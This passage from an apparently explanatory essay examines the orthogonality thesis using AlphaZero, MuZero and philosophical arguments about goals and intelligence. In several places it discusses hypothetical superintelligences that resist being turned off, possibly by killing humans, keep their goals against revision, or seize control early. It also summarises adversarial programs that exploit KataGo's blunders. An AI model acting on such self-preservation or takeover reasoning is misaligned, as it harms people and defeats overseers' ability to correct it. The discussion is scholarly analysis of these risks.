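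The low likelihood for H3 depends on taking "intelligence" to mean the learning method. If it means the skill of a trained network, H3 is more plausible, because a network trained on ordinary Hex could not play misère Hex at all. Suppose this failure had a probability of 0.9 under H3 and 0.5 under each of the others. The probability of H3 would then rise from about 0.03 to 0.05. The original results would also have a higher likelihood under H3 with this definition, since DeepMind needed a separate network for every game.

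H1 and H2 lead to the same prediction about AlphaZero because, under H2, goals begin to converge only when an agent can reason about them. A test that separates the two hypotheses would need an agent that can represent other goals, compare them with its own and act on its conclusion. The agent would also need to start with a goal that general reasoners are supposed to reject. If the probability of such an agent keeping its goal were 0.8 under H1, 0.3 under H2 and 0.1 under H3, then seeing it do so would raise H1 from its posterior in the table to about 0.72 and lower H2 to about 0.27. The test would provide little evidence if training continually reimposed the goal, as it does in AlphaZero.

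Without such a test, the choice between H1 and H2 depends on arguments about the priors. Armstrong considers convergence very unlikely because it implies that designers with almost any goal would fail to build a superintelligence that shared that goal, even if they knew about convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. He also suggests that design failures might widen the range of goals just as well as narrow it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he refutes only the most extreme version of convergence, since goals could still converge strongly in practice even if a determined designer could produce an exception.

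### Whether skill at games is intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

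AlphaZero does badly by this standard. It played 44 million games to master chess, roughly 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years.

A defender of the argument can answer that Bostrom's thesis concerns only skill at choosing means to ends, and that AlphaZero has a great deal of this skill within chess, even though it learned slowly. Slow learning would be evidence that intelligence and goals are linked only if the program learned to pursue some goals much more efficiently than others for reasons unrelated to the game.

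This answer defends the argument for narrow skill, but the thesis also covers machines that can do almost anything. In a discussion under the online essay *Chess bots do not have goals*, a MIRI staff member describes the chess example as an existence proof that machines can outperform people at a cognitive task and can pursue one end coherently over a long game. The staff member argues that if a machine can do this in a game with a certain number of variables, one could eventually do it in a game with a hundred times as many. That is a reasonable argument about how far capabilities could grow, but it doesn't show that the range of possible goals would stay as wide while they grew, which is where H1 and H2 disagree.

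### Can a narrow goal produce a general intelligence?

Most discussions of the thesis start with a general intelligence and consider what goals it could have. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, another online essay, recommends starting with a goal and asking whether anyone could realistically build a general intelligence that has it. Experiments can address this question, and the essay argues that the answer so far is no. Researchers have trained systems on narrow goals since the early days of reinforcement learning, and none of those systems has become generally intelligent. Protein-folding programs only fold proteins, and chess engines do not model anything beyond the board. The essay suggests that this is because a narrow objective gives a system too little to learn from.

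The reframing from "could exist" to "could be built at a realistic cost" is useful because the second question matters more to developers. But chess engines are weak evidence for the essay's answer. A network that receives only a chess position and can only choose a move has no way to learn about the outside world, whatever its objective. Its goal and its environment are both narrow, so nobody can tell which of them kept it from becoming more general.

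Silver and colleagues predicted the opposite result for an agent with a narrow goal in a rich environment, such as their pebble collector. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some researchers go further and consider reinforcement learning a necessary part of any general problem-solver. The AlphaZero results cannot settle which view is right, because nobody has given AlphaZero a narrow goal in a rich environment.

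Developers can also train a model on broad data first and reward a narrow goal afterwards, as Li and colleagues did when they taught language models to win simple games. A model might learn most of what people have written, then go through enormous further training with the single aim of never losing at chess. It could know about opponents, tournament rules and power switches, and its actions might not be limited to legal moves. The failure of earlier chess engines to generalise is weak evidence of what such a model would do. The essay's evidence about language models is also out of date, because it describes them as poor at understanding images, which is no longer true of the leading ones.

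### Agents that can assess their own goals

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning abilities that match or exceed people's in nearly every domain. But the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics and ask whether its goals were worth having.

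Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk say this machine would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and might conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing all humans is bad, or that it ought to reflect on its goal. They consider it arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

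Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about whether killing is bad. But intelligence includes the ability to reject false claims, which is why a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing people is not bad in itself, and the machine would be right to reject the claim that it is. The machine could also consider adopting a new goal, but it would need a standard for comparing the new goal with the old one. The standard it already has is its present goal, and by that standard it will nearly always be better to keep that goal.

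Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser gave up its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would accept because that would lead to more paperclips. He also admits that his reply is less secure if moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals.

When a biologist asked why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better. This makes final goals stable almost by definition, but it leaves open how many of the machines people might build would have final goals of that kind.

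Peter Railton, also a philosopher, makes a claim about what is likely, based partly on research on psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a machine with high general intelligence might become sensitive to moral considerations by default, and removing this sensitivity might damage its other abilities. Dung answers both arguments by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their recommendations.

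Dung's distinction is a good answer to anyone who claims that a superintelligence must be moral. It is a less complete answer to Railton, because he is concerned with what usually happens and his word "responsiveness" could cover motivation as well as understanding. Dung also has to explain why people often revise their deepest goals if intelligent machines would not. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food, which they do not revise, but hunger strikers set that drive aside for a cause. His stronger suggestion is that reasoning may help to shape people's goals, while in many AI systems a separate training process determines them.

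Some philosophers believe that moral judgement is motivating in itself, a view called moral internalism. Internalism seems to imply that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence that knew them would want to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A machine could still say that killing was wrong and then kill everyone, and an internalist would conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement.

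AlphaZero supports neither side, because it cannot consider whether killing is bad or whether winning at Go is worthwhile. It resembles the Go player that Müller and Cannon imagined, but its failure to change its goal is not evidence about agents that can consider such questions.

### Does the trained agent aim at the reward?

MIRI describes Stockfish as having a clear goal, since nothing its opponent does can make it play less hard to win. But in the same document, MIRI argues that training usually gives an AI unpredictable proxies for its training objective. It compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. If this happened in AlphaZero, its goal could differ from its reward, and the third premise of the argument would be false.

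People disagree about whether AlphaZero aims at the reward it was trained on. Some argue that the reward shaped the network during training, but the finished program doesn't necessarily aim at it. The program searches for positions that the network rates highly, and those ratings could reflect things that accompanied winning in past games, such as capturing pieces. Others argue that the network only stores the results of earlier searches to save time. With enough search, every line of play would reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, so errors in the network's ratings would no longer matter. Programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when this makes a win more certain, so they don't seem to value these things for their own sake.

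The second view is correct about AlphaZero in the limit of unlimited search, but real games are far from that limit. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1,225 sequences of two moves. AlphaZero's 800 simulations in training could not cover them all. Outside the last few moves of a game, most of its evaluations come from the network. The misère Hex results showed that this reliance on the network can matter a great deal.

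MuZero is a harder case for the second view, because its search runs entirely inside the learned model. Searching for longer makes MuZero better at finding actions that its network predicts will be rewarding, but only further training can correct those predictions.

Only positions that the network misjudges can distinguish between the two possible goals, and an opponent can search for such positions. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, and these won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn the method and win without a computer's help. Superhuman strength against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't make a program safe from a player who looks for its mistakes. The blunders don't prove that KataGo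 had a goal other than winning, since a player whose goal is to win can still misjudge a position.

*Chess bots do not have goals* raises a different doubt, about whether chess programs have goals at all. A chess program doesn't object to illegal moves, set traps that work only on weak players or look for more games to win. Many possible goals would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the outside world. The essay argues that training cannot favour those few, because it never rewards anything outside the board. A MIRI staff member who replied agrees that chess programs are harmless, but says this is because they have very few possible actions, and that they do pursue a goal with those actions.

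The two sides agree about everything a chess program does, so their dispute is mainly about the word "goal". Dung uses a modest definition, on which a goal is a pattern in behaviour and AlphaZero has one. But if AlphaZero's goal is only a pattern in its legal moves, the experiments show that training can combine skill with many such patterns, not that it can give a machine a chosen goal that would guide it in situations unlike those it was trained on.

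### Goals and beliefs that may not separate

The orthogonality thesis treats goals and intelligence as separate components of an agent. In *the obliqueness thesis*, an online essay, Jessica Taylor argues that real agents do not divide so neatly. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the "diagonal" view that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

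One of Taylor's arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can often explain the same behaviour. Suppose one gambler thinks a horse has a 20% chance of winning and values the prize at 10 points. Another thinks the chance is 10% and values the prize at 20. Both will pay up to 2 points for the bet, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which is more optimistic and which cares more about the prize. Taylor argues that if intelligence affects beliefs, it is doubtful that it leaves values unaffected.

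AlphaZero's value network outputs a single number that combines a forecast of the game's outcome with the worth of that outcome. A value of 0.2 could mean a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. It could also mean a certain draw, if the designers had made a draw worth 0.2. This is partly why nobody can change a trained network's objective by editing one component. The independence thesis describes the training method, where the scoring code is separate, much better than it describes the finished agent.

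AlphaZero also acquires its goal and the skill to achieve it together, through training. An untrained network chooses its moves almost at random, so nothing in its behaviour shows that it is pursuing checkmate. These experiments therefore produced no unskilled agent that already had the goal and later became intelligent.

Taylor's other main argument is that people describe their goals in terms of the things they believe exist, and a more intelligent agent may replace those ideas with better ones. "Paperclip" is a useful idea at roughly human intelligence, but it may not fit well into a complete physical theory, and nobody has a satisfactory method for translating an old goal into new concepts. AlphaZero never faced this problem, because the rules of chess define checkmate regardless of what it learns. MuZero's internal description of a game changes as it learns, but its reward comes from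 the game and doesn't have to be translated.

Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips replaces a strange value with a strange belief about payment, so the example relies on the overlap between beliefs and values that she describes. A more intelligent person would also revise their beliefs about what the aliens wanted and which of them would pay.

Her case is strongest against the claim that goals add no extra difficulty. It is much weaker against the claim that intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal, and she admits that her arguments are intuitive and not mathematically rigorous. As she says, no measurement supports her guess that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off" from the diagonal. In a comment, Wei Dai adds that people would still need to choose a machine's values in practice as long as superintelligences could end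 up with different ones.

### Goals that have to survive

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic because intelligence evolved through selection. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. Similarly, MuZero's model is trained to predict only what matters for its reward. But in both cases, the objective shapes what the agent knows. This implies that an agent with a different objective will know different things, but it does not show that there are objectives an intelligent agent cannot have.

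*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that a narrow goal, such as maximising paperclips, would not usually last in a machine that improves itself and competes with others. The machine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its changing picture of the world, and would resist changes that might make it more effective. Rivals that valued intelligence and power directly would have neither problem, so they should tend to win. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and does not expect intelligent machines to be kind.

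A commenter replies that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that large numbers of fast programs that need few resources might beat sophisticated ones. The essay takes more seriously the possibility that a machine with a narrow goal could gain control so early that it had no rivals left. It also says that its view would be weakened if, for example, increasingly capable models kept their training targets while their understanding of the world changed.

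AlphaZero trained only against players with the same objective, so no version competed with a rival that had a more useful goal than checkmate. A program that sought power could not have gained any on a chessboard. The games therefore lacked the pressure on which this prediction depends. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that for more or less any combination of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The strong version is that they are compatible in every environment, including those where other agents treat a machine differently because of its goal. AlphaZero and MuZero provide examples for the weak version, in environments where nothing else reacts to an agent's goal.
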